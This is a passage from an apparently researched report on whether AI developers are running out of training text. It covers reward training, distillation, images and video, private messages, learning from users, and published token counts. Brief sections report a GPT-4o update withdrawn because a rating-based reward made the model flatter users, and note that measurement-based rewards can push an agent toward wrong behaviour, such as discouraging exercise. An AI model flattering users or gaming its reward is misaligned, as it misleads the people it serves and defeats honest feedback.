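Ord accepts much of this. His figures are upper limits, and he notes that much internet text has little value to users. He also suggests that scoring partial success could provide more useful bits. His main worry is that reward training will help mostly in the areas where developers have set tasks, whereas pretraining improves a model in thousands of areas that nobody chose, from particle physics to fashion advice.

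### On-policy distillation and denser rewards

Developers can give more feedback per attempt. A process reward scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. On-policy distillation scores every token. The student model writes an attempt, and a teacher model calculates the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. The score for a token *x* is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x)-\log \pi_{\text{student}}(x),$$

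where each π is a model's probability for *x* given everything before it. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the score is −2.3 nats, and training makes that choice less likely. Unlike a student that imitates finished solutions by its teacher, this student gets corrections in situations that its own choices led to.

The method allows a direct test of the bit count. Thinking Machines Lab trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with rewards on maths problems, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. Reward training took 70 steps, and distillation reached the same test score in fewer than 10. Distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute in total, partly because it could work with shorter attempts and smaller batches.

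If learning were proportional to bits, feedback on each of thousands of tokens would have made training thousands of times more efficient. Counting bits correctly predicts that this feedback makes training more efficient, but greatly overstates the gain. The researchers suggest that reward training spends most of its compute searching for a good strategy, and that copying the strategy takes little compute once a model has found it.

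Alibaba's Qwen team had earlier reported a similar saving. One of its models started at 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Reward training raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) counts Thinking Machines Lab's replication of this result as independent confirmation. But distillation needs a teacher model already better at the task, and a developer without one would first have to train one, for example with rewards.

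### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reward training scales. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of 53,000 maths problems, from which they held back 1,000 for testing. The share of attempts that succeeded, *R*, followed an S-shaped curve as compute *C* increased:

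$$R = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting success rate and *A* is the ceiling. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* controls how steep the curve is. With *B* at about 2, as in some fits of the team's best method, the model makes 80% of its gain by twice *C*<sub>mid</sub> and 99% by ten times *C*<sub>mid</sub>, after which more compute on the same problems adds almost nothing.

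Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the curve's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, an increase well above the 0.02 margin between repeated runs. A larger model, given a sixth as much compute for reward training, beat the 8-billion-parameter model.

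Ceilings estimated from short runs are less reliable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of two runs. One was the S-curve, and the other had no ceiling, so each doubling of compute added the same gain. The two were often almost indistinguishable over that range. When training continued to step 350, a model trained only on maths followed the formula without a ceiling more closely, while a model trained on maths and code levelled off, as the S-curve predicted.

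The gains also depend on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, because repeating the whole process many times with large language models would cost too much. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and rewarded them for solving puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reward training, a model's pretraining loss predicted how well it did after a given amount of reward training. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster.

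The best share of compute for reward training rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reward training as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. The chess results suggest that a developer with no new text should put more compute into reward training, but that a weaker pretrained model would limit what this training achieves. Shen and colleagues found the same dependence on pretraining in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Nobody has published a comparable test at frontier scale.

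In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord expects poor returns from scaling up reward training further. Using benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimates that reward training needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when the model answers. *How well does RL scale*, an online version of the essay, extends the estimate to pretraining. It implies that reward training would need about a million times more compute to produce a gain as large as the one between successive GPT generations.

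Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on scaling reward training and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. The million-fold figure also comes from multiplying several rough conversions, so it is at best a guess at the order of magnitude.

### Does reward training add abilities?

If rewards only make a model more reliable at what it learned from text, they cannot fully replace text. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They compared reward-trained models with the versions they started from, mostly members of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt passes this test with probability

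$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of science and maths problems called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 31% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only one.

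Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in a school-maths test and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. They concluded that reward training raises the probability of solutions the original model could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems the model can solve. Distillation from a stronger model could widen that range.

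Cheng and colleagues found that reward training could either narrow or widen the range of problems a model could solve. Narrowing was most common in maths. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model rarely solved, training on maths raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

On 240 questions, reward training also reduced the average number of distinct methods the model used per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new methods, because a method that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of 16 answers.

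In the chess experiments, reward training on easy puzzles mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could raise the probability of correct moves that the model had given almost no chance, though it also reinforced some wrong moves. Shen and colleagues cite evidence from two other teams that reward training does more than reinforce existing preferences. Yuan and colleagues found that it combined existing skills into new ones, while Sun and colleagues saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

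The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so with enough attempts it could produce any solution. If its chance of success on each attempt is one in a million, 1,024 attempts would find the solution only 0.1% of the time. If training raised the chance per attempt to 50%, that would look like a new ability to any user, even though training had only changed existing probabilities. Cheng and colleagues prove that such changes can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves within a fixed number of attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating success over many attempts as a perfect measure of what a model can do.

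Most of the evidence suggests that reward-based training in published experiments mainly sharpens abilities the model already has, with real gains on some tasks that the original model seldom solved. But Yue and colleagues mostly tested short runs on small models. Longer training might go further, since each newly reliable skill could raise the model's success rate on harder tasks from almost zero to a level high enough for it to learn from them.

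### Rewards from ordinary text

Ordinary text can also supply rewards. Two methods from 2025, Reinforcement Pre-Training and RLP, let a model write down some reasoning before it predicts the next token of a document. Reinforcement Pre-Training rewards the model if its prediction is right. RLP rewards the reasoning by how much it raises the probability of the true token:

$$r = \log p(x\mid\text{context},\text{reasoning})-\log p(x\mid\text{context}).$$

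In the earlier example of Marie Curie's age at death, suppose a model gives "66" a probability of 0.2 straight away, but 0.9 after subtracting the years and checking the months. The reward is ln(0.9/0.2), or 1.5 nats.

This turns almost any document into a set of tasks with answers, even in fields where nobody has written a checker. It resembles the second experiment by Ruan and colleagues, in which a model favoured the reasoning that best explained the real text. But the reward depends on what the author wrote, so it also favours reasoning that leads to the author's mistakes.

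Compute is the main obstacle. Suppose a model writes 16 pieces of reasoning, each 200 tokens long, for a single target token. Generating and training on these 3,200 tokens takes about 25,600 FLOP per parameter, more than 4,000 times as much as ordinary training on the target. Doing this for only one token in a thousand would still take over four times as much compute as an ordinary pass over the text. The method therefore makes most sense for tokens that are hard to predict but possible to work out.

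### The supply of tasks and checkers

Someone has to make the tasks for reward training, along with the programs that check the answers. The sets in published experiments are small.

| Experiment | Type of task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Maths | about 10,000 |
| A coding model tested by Yue and colleagues | Programming | 12,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Maths | 48,000 |
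| Khatri and colleagues | Maths | 53,000 |
| Shen and colleagues | Chess puzzles | 156,000 |

At 200 tokens per problem, the 53,000 maths problems would total about 11 million tokens, less than a millionth of a 15-trillion-token training set. But a model can attempt the same problem many times. In 200 training steps, Cheng and colleagues' models made 1.6 million attempts at 48,000 problems in only about two passes through the set.

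Reusing problems has limits, as reusing text does. Thinking Machines Lab warns that repeated reward training on the same problem often leads a model, especially a large one, to memorise the answer. Denser feedback reduces this memorisation. Using on-policy distillation, the company's researchers trained a model on 5,120 attempts at a single maths problem, and the model came close to its teacher's performance on the AIME.

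Tasks also become less useful for training as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues got a higher ceiling when they stopped using problems the model solved at least 90% of the time. A more capable model therefore needs harder tasks, which are likely to cost more to make. Suppose an expert paid $100 an hour takes as long to prepare a task as to do it. If each task takes an hour and a half, 53,000 tasks would cost about $8 million. If each takes a month of work, or 160 hours, they would cost about $850 million.

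Apart from money, the lack of reliable automatic checks in many fields limits reward-based training. A program can test code or compare a number with the right answer, but it cannot settle whether a legal argument is sound or a business plan is wise. Developers can ask experts or another model to grade such work, but the reward is only as reliable as the grader. Checkers make mistakes even in maths. Yue and colleagues read a reward-trained model's answers to six of the hardest AIME problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for only four.

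Training on maths does not reliably improve a model at other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same maths problems, and on many tasks outside maths one improved while the other got worse. A developer who wants a model to improve at law will probably need legal tasks and a way to grade them.

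## Images, video, private records and interaction as further data

People produce photographs, videos and private messages as well as public text, and a model can gather new data by acting and observing what happens. These sources can relieve a shortage of text only if they supply enough tokens and training on those tokens improves a model's language ability.

### Counting images and video in tokens

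To train on an image, a developer usually cuts it into square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers that takes the place of a text token. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. A video becomes a series of images, often one per second.

Many of these tokens are redundant, because neighbouring patches of an image, such as patches of sky, often look alike. Villalobos and colleagues therefore estimated how many text tokens an image is worth. One earlier study suggested that an image contains at least as much information as 3 text tokens, while common encoders use hundreds of tokens per image. They took the geometric mean, about 30. At that rate, 10 trillion pictures, about a trillion a year for ten years, are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens. The estimate covers all the pictures people take, including those that stay on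 their phones.

The paper's estimate for video is 1,350 trillion tokens. People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 10 trillion seconds over ten years. YouTube accounts for 7% of internet traffic, so if its share of all video is similar, the total is about 135 trillion seconds. At the paper's stated 30 tokens per second, that would be about 4,000 trillion tokens, but the published figure matches a rate of 10 tokens per second.

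Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, counts 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet. It assigns 22 tokens to each image and each second of video, because one efficient encoder represents an image in 32 tokens, which hold about as much information as 22 text tokens. The total depends far more on the choice of encoder than on the number of images.

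| Text tokens per image or second of video | 10 trillion images or seconds | 135 trillion seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 trillion | 405 trillion |
| 10 | 100 trillion | 1,350 trillion |
| 22 | 220 trillion | 2,970 trillion |
| 30 | 300 trillion | 4,050 trillion |
| 1,024 | 10,240 trillion | 138,240 trillion |

Villalobos and colleagues conclude that images and video are not enough to prevent a shortage. If every token they count were as good as a text token, the raw stock would be about four times as large, but demand growing by a factor of √5 a year would match that increase in less than two years. Epoch AI is more optimistic and estimates that text, images, video and audio together could supply between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion effective tokens.

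The optimism comes from the top of that range. The central estimate for images and video is about 440 trillion tokens, well below Villalobos and colleagues' 1,650 trillion. That much data would postpone a shortage by about nine months. Epoch AI says it would allow training runs ten times larger than text alone would. By the square-root rule, though, nearly doubling a raw stock of 500 trillion tokens allows only about 3.5 times as much compute.

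To reach the top of the range, Epoch AI assumes 2,000 trillion tokens of text and a combined 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each. It doubles this total to allow for growth by 2030, discards 80% as low-quality and counts ten passes over the rest as if each pass were new data. Counting ten passes is doubtful for images. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) found that repeating image or audio data beyond about two passes added very little. At every model size they tested, five passes over 5 billion tokens did worse than one pass over roughly 15 billion. If visual data is limited to two passes, the same calculation gives only about 11,000 trillion tokens.

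Developers can also transcribe the speech in videos into ordinary text. If half of YouTube's 10 trillion seconds of video contain speech at 130 words a minute, the transcripts would come to about 14 trillion tokens before filtering, nearly enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Much of this speech never appeared in writing, so transcribing it would add to the stock of human text, but the speech belongs to the speakers and the platform controls access to it.

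### Does training on images improve language?

Both estimates count a visual token as if it could replace a text token. Experiments on mixed training test this assumption.

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, code, speech and images. They compared the loss on a mixture of two kinds with the average loss of two models trained separately:

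$$L_{\text{mix}} = \frac{L_1+L_2}{2} - C + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

*C* is the benefit from what the two kinds of data have in common, and the last two terms are the penalty for making them compete for the same model. The penalty shrinks as the model and dataset grow, while *C* stays fixed. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the point where the benefit exceeds the penalty a "competition barrier". A model with 30 billion parameters trained on speech and text did significantly better than separate models for each. The result is encouraging, but a developer can't tell from an improvement in the average of two losses how much text the speech replaced.

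More recent experiments measure the loss on text directly. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of video. The model trained with video was slightly better at predicting held-out web text but slightly worse on a less familiar collection of notes. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, adding 520 billion tokens of new text instead would have lowered the loss by about 0.024 nats. The video therefore did little harm to text prediction, but it provided little of the benefit expected from more text.

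Adding images with captions to the training data made text prediction slightly worse. Raw video did not have this effect, so Tong and colleagues suspect that the cause is the captions, which differ from ordinary web text.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion tokens of text, and added as many as 75 billion tokens of images and accompanying text. Average scores on 16 text tests barely changed. With the largest addition, a model could match the text loss of a text-only model using about 10% less compute on text, but 16.9% more compute in total.

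That small saving on text probably came from the captions. In *More Than Seeing* (2026), a group with several of the same researchers trained pairs of models on identical text. One model in each pair saw the images, and the other saw a blank token in place of each image token. The average difference in loss on ordinary text was 0.006%, so the images themselves contributed nothing measurable.

The pictures did help with some text-only questions. On tests of spatial reasoning, the largest model scored 44.3% with images and 39.9% with blanks. On one test, which asks for a sequence of moves to rearrange stacked blocks, images raised the score from 21.0% to 27.6%. The advantage was only about 1.2 percentage points for the next two smaller models, and each comparison involves a single pair of models, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, one would expect this kind of gain if pictures show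 things that writers rarely spell out, such as what happens to the top block when someone moves the one below it.

Images can also interfere with text. Khandelwal and colleagues fitted a law to 268 runs that mixed text, images and audio, with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. If images make up a share *h* of the training tokens, the law multiplies the effective amount of text by *e<sup>vh</sup>*, where *v* is positive if images help and negative if they hurt. If *v* were −0.5 and images made up a fifth of the training tokens, the text would be worth about 10% less. They found that text and images interfered with each other, whereas audio had almost no effect on text.

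Differences in design may explain why this team found interference and others found almost none. This team trained shared parameters to predict both image tokens and text. Wu and colleagues computed the loss only on text, and Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate parameters in part of each layer. Separate parameters protect language ability, but they may also limit how much it gains from images.

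The clearest case of images replacing text is training on pictures of document pages. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) continued the training of existing models on scientific PDFs, either as extracted text or as page images. The page images led to better results on text-only scientific reasoning. Extraction can scramble equations and tables, which an image preserves. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a scientific model trained with the same method alongside ordinary text training. The method gets more out of documents that developers already have, but it doesn't add new ones.

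### Code, formal languages and scientific data

Muennighoff and colleagues found that code can replace half of the text in a training set without lowering scores on language tasks. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), by Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, found that adding code can raise scores compared with training on text alone, with relative gains of up to 8.2% on natural-language reasoning and up to 4.2% on world knowledge. Code may help because a program often depends on something defined hundreds of lines earlier, so learning to predict it teaches a model to use distant context. The main limit is the small supply of public code.

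Artificial sequences have no such limit. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu and colleagues trained a model first on strings from formal languages, such as correctly matched brackets, and then on ordinary text. The strings contain no facts, but to predict a closing bracket, the model must remember which bracket was opened. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way reached the same loss as one trained only on about 1.6 billion tokens of text, using a third fewer tokens. If this gain held at frontier scale, it would postpone a shortage by about six months. The gain probably shrinks at that scale, because a model trained on trillions of tokens has plenty of chances to learn the same skills from text.

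Villalobos and colleagues estimate that astronomy and genomics data are equivalent to about a million trillion tokens, roughly a thousand times as much as text, images and video. However, these data are noisy and extremely repetitive, and it is unknown whether training a model to predict DNA makes it any better at predicting English.

### Private messages and social media

Private text is already human language, so learning from it does not depend on transfer from another modality. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens.

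The total text on the platforms is estimated from four sites, by dividing the estimated text on each site by its share of web traffic. Facebook's 3 billion users write about 10 trillion tokens a year, or 100 trillion over a decade. Facebook has 3.6% of traffic, which gives a total of about 3,000 trillion. The same calculation for Reddit gives only 140 trillion, and the average across the four sites is 760 trillion, so the estimate is reliable only to within a factor of ten.

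For messaging, they started from the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020. An average WhatsApp message has 5.66 words, which they converted to 4.5 tokens, for a total of 165 trillion tokens a year. At their own rate of 0.8 words per token, 5.66 words should be about 7 tokens, and the total about 260 trillion.

Even so, using all of this text would delay a shortage only briefly. Villalobos and colleagues add both sources to a high estimate of about 1,000 trillion tokens for the indexed web, which triples the stock and delays a shortage by about a year and a half. With their median estimate of 510 trillion tokens, the delay would be two years.

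Developers are unlikely to get most of this data. People wrote these messages for friends and family, and a model can repeat text it has memorised, so training on them could reveal a private conversation to a stranger and would invite lawsuits. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that even Meta cannot read them. The rest is split among competing companies, so no single developer could combine it all in one run. The messages are probably also poor training data, since a six-word message often makes sense only to someone who knows what the conversation is about. Cagnetta and colleagues theorise that much of the remaining learning signal lies in distant context, which would make short messages among the least useful kinds of text.

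### Text written to order

A developer could pay people to write instead. The estimate by Villalobos and colleagues for 10 million people typing 8 hours a day assumes 40 words a minute:

$$10^{7}\times 40\times 60\times 8\times 365 \approx 70\times10^{12}\ \text{words a year}.$$

That is about 88 trillion tokens, close to the compute-based demand curve's rise of 80 trillion in 2026 alone. The work would take 29 billion hours and, at $10 an hour, cost $290 billion. This comes to about $3,300 per million tokens, compared with around $140 per million for books bought at $20 each. The assumed speed is also optimistic, because few people can compose careful prose at 40 words a minute all day.

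Developers buy expert writing because they need small amounts of text that the web lacks. People rarely publish every step of a tax audit or the reasoning behind a diagnosis. A few thousand worked examples can show a model how to do such a task and give graders a standard for judging its attempts.

OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments of 2022 showed that a small dataset can have a large effect. OpenAI trained GPT-3 models on about 13,000 example prompts, many with answers written by hired workers, and then on human rankings of the models' outputs. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The examples taught the model to use what it had learned in pretraining in the way people wanted, and added few facts.

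In October 2025 Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to produce and grade training data, said it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That is about $550 million a year. If each hour produced 1,000 tokens, a year's work would come to about 6 billion tokens, or 0.04% of a 15-trillion-token training set. Villalobos and colleagues expected spending on data to overtake spending on compute if data became the bottleneck, but even if much of that money went to expert writing, it could still supply only a tiny share of pretraining text.

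### Learning from users and software

Conversations with users provide more text as a product becomes more popular. According to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day in early 2024. If users typed one word for every ten they received, they would have written about 4.6 trillion tokens a year, compared with the less than 3 trillion usable tokens that new pages in Common Crawl add each year. But many prompts are near-copies of each other, and using them raises the same privacy problems as using private messages.

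Users' reactions may be more useful as training data than what they write. In 2025 the company behind Cursor, a code editor, described how it retrains its suggestion model on whether programmers accept each suggestion. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted those it made at a 28% higher rate. This is direct evidence that a model can learn from use, though only for one narrow task where the user responds within seconds.

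Training on user approval can also encourage unwanted behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. The company said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

Software gives faster and more reliable feedback. When a model runs a program, the computer returns an output or an error message that the model could not always have predicted. Developers can reward the model when the program works, and can also use the output as text for next-token training. In 2025 Meta trained its Code World Model partly on records of running Python programs that show how variables change after each line. Developers can produce an almost unlimited number of such records, but a model trained on them mostly learns how software behaves.

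They also require compute. Epoch AI notes that DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, as to train its network.

### Silver and Sutton's "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue for learning from interaction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality human data, and that imitating people cannot produce discoveries that people have not made. An agent that acts and observes the results creates its own data, and the data improve as the agent does.

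In their proposal, agents learn continuously over months or years rather than from short, separate conversations. The rewards come from measurements of the world, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, instead of a person's opinion of an answer. For instance, a health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and use the user's feedback to adjust which measurements count.

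Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started from about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof and a companion geometry system solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for learning from interaction because a computer can check a proof quickly and with certainty. A user's health may take three months to respond to an assistant's advice, so each user supplies about four results a year, and many other things affect each result. Rewards based on measurements can also encourage the wrong behaviour. For example, an agent rewarded for lowering a user's heart rate might discourage exercise. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods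 would give people fewer opportunities to step in.

Learning from experience also depends on text at the start, because an agent that never succeeds gets no useful reward. Silver and Sutton therefore make a stronger case for going beyond human knowledge than for training without human data.

Physical experiments are the slowest source of data. A laboratory that ran 10,000 experiments a day and recorded each in 1,000 tokens would need about 4,100 years to produce 15 trillion tokens. But experiments reveal facts that no text contains, and Villalobos and colleagues think models will eventually have to learn from them to surpass human knowledge of the world.

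### LeCun's case for video

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that language contains too little information about the world to produce human-level intelligence. He often compares a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes. A training set of 15 trillion tokens has about 7 × 10¹³ bytes, roughly a seventeenth as much. Tong and colleagues, including LeCun, call text a "lossy compression of reality" that misses much of the world's physics and geometry, and say that good text is running out.

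Comparing bytes overstates the advantage of vision, because most of what the eye sees is the same from one moment to the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason without this input, so neither requires vision. To deal with the redundancy in video, LeCun proposes a model that predicts an abstract summary of the next part of the video instead of every pixel. Predicting every pixel wastes effort on details such as the movement of leaves, which a summary can leave out.

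Meta tested this design in V-JEPA 2 (2025). The researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could then plan a robot's movements in laboratories it had not seen, and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. This is good evidence that ordinary video can greatly reduce the amount of robot data a model needs. Tong and colleagues report that in navigation, too, the ability to predict what a camera will see next came mainly from general video rather than recordings made for the task.

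Neither result shows that video can replace text in training a language model. In Tong and colleagues' comparison, doubling the training data by adding video left text prediction almost unchanged. LeCun could reply that predicting web text is the wrong test of whether a model understands the physical world, and the gains in spatial reasoning reported in *More Than Seeing* give him some support. But a developer who needs a model to know more law or chemistry would gain little from more video unless it included spoken explanations of the subject.

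## What developers' training runs and statements show

Developers train models at a scale the experiments could not reach. Some publish how much text they used and how they prepared it, though the companies with the most capable models publish the least. It is harder to isolate causes from these reports than from the experiments, because a new model usually differs from the last one in its design, data and later training all at once.

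### Published token counts since 2024

Most of the counts come from developers that let anyone download their models. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives more detail than most in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026) covers a smaller model by Motif Technologies. Nearly all the recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. The parameter counts in the table include only these active parameters.

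| Model | Date | Tokens (trillions) | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens per active parameter | Repeats and model-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 | 405 | 39 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 | 72 | 250 | Some model-written text |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 | 37 | 400 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 | 17 | 2,400 | – |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 | 22 | 1,600 | Trillions of model-written tokens |
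| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 32 | 480 | Some sources rewritten up to twice |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 5.9 | 32 | 180 | Best web pages used up to 7 times |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | December 2025 | 27 | 15 | 1,800 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 | 49 | 670 | Auto-generated web pages removed |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 20 | 55 | 360 | Some model-written text |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | 13 | 950 | About 70% from Nvidia's Nemotron datasets |
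| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 45 | 16 | 2,800 | Weaker models' output removed; some sources repeated |

The counts are only roughly comparable, because each developer measures text with its own tokenizer. Motif's tokenizer fits more text into each token than most, so its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers *Motif 3* compares. The totals for Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also include images.

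Several well-known developers are missing from the 2026 rows. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Medium 3.5 in April 2026, but no token count is public. There is also no public count for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 or Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, although both companies published counts for earlier models.

### The 2024 forecast two years on

Villalobos and colleagues forecast that the largest training datasets would grow by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would go from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 58 trillion in 2026, or between 36 trillion and 90 trillion given the forecast's interval. The highest published count is 48 trillion, a little below the central forecast and well within the range. Xiaomi reached it with its MiMo-V2.5 models in April 2026 and did not exceed it with MiMo-V2.6 in September.

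Growth looks slower when measured from Llama 3, which was already ahead of the trend when Meta released the first version, trained on 15 trillion tokens, in April 2024. An increase from 15 trillion to 48 trillion in two years is growth of 1.8 times a year, just below the bottom of the interval. At that rate, the largest published dataset would match the central estimate of the effective stock, 300 trillion tokens, in about mid-2029, compared with mid-2028 at 2.4 times a year.

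Natural text has probably grown more slowly than these totals. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on seven text-only tokens for every token of mixed text and image data, so about 39 trillion of its 45 trillion tokens were text alone. That is growth of about 1.8 times a year from DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion. The 39 trillion include repeats, since *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* mentions different numbers of passes for different sources but doesn't give the numbers.

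The counts have risen mainly because developers train small models for longer. By the 6*ND* rule, Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only about 10²⁵, yet DeepSeek's model trained on twice as many tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁵ FLOP would call for fewer than 6 trillion tokens. (Researchers fitted that ratio to models that use all their parameters for every token, so it may not be exact for mixtures of experts.)

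Published usage has therefore fallen somewhat behind the forecast, and developers have met part of their growing demand with repeated text, rewritten text and images. Nobody can calculate how large that part is, because most developers don't say how many distinct tokens of natural text they used. The forecast was also about the largest training runs, and the companies that carry them out no longer publish token counts, so a closed model could have trained on 100 trillion tokens in 2026 without anyone outside the company knowing.

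### Repeating, rewriting and loosening the filters

Some kinds of text run short well before the total supply does. The company Poolside had this problem with its Laguna M.1 model, according to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). Poolside trained its models on more than 30 trillion tokens from a pool of about 27 trillion unique tokens, so each would have appeared only about 1.1 times if it had used the whole pool evenly. But the team had filtered its web text strictly and set the mixture by hand, and it found "excessive repetition in high-value subsets".

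Poolside responded by loosening its web filters, adding large amounts of rewritten text and replacing the hand-made mixture with an automatic method. Loosening the filters is consistent with Sedova and colleagues' finding that the best quality filter becomes looser as the amount of training grows. It also supports the suspicion that the usable share of the web isn't fixed, and that developers accept lower-quality pages when they need more text.

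Other developers repeat text on purpose. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes training the Loopie models for four passes over 570 billion unique tokens of high-quality web text instead of one pass over a larger, weaker collection. The developers chose repetition because it had worked better in their earlier experiments. Muennighoff and colleagues also found almost no harm at about four passes. The larger Loopie model has 20 billion parameters, or 0.035 per unique token, so the one-parameter penalty from Lovelace and colleagues would be only 0.002 nats.

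In a second stage, the Loopie models trained on a mixture of about 1.26 trillion tokens. At least 17.6% was web text from a dataset whose name identifies it as synthetic, and another 27.8% was examples in the style used for fine-tuning. Developers rarely publish such exact figures. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model by the Korean company SK Telecom, describes producing synthetic text both from existing documents and from a list of topics. The model's published total of 8.2 trillion tokens therefore doesn't show how much of the text people wrote.

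DeepSeek takes a more cautious view of synthetic text. It removed poor machine translations and the output of less capable models from the training data for V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls such text "implicit duplication", because it mostly restates existing information, and warns that it may do harm over a long training run. DeepSeek is still developing ways to use models to improve its training data, and expects to produce synthetic text on a large scale later. It therefore seems to object only to text that adds little, and might accept good rewrites.

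### How Moonshot AI rewrote text for Kimi K2

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. According to the company's July 2025 technical report, the team assumed that good text was running short and tried to make the model learn more from each token.

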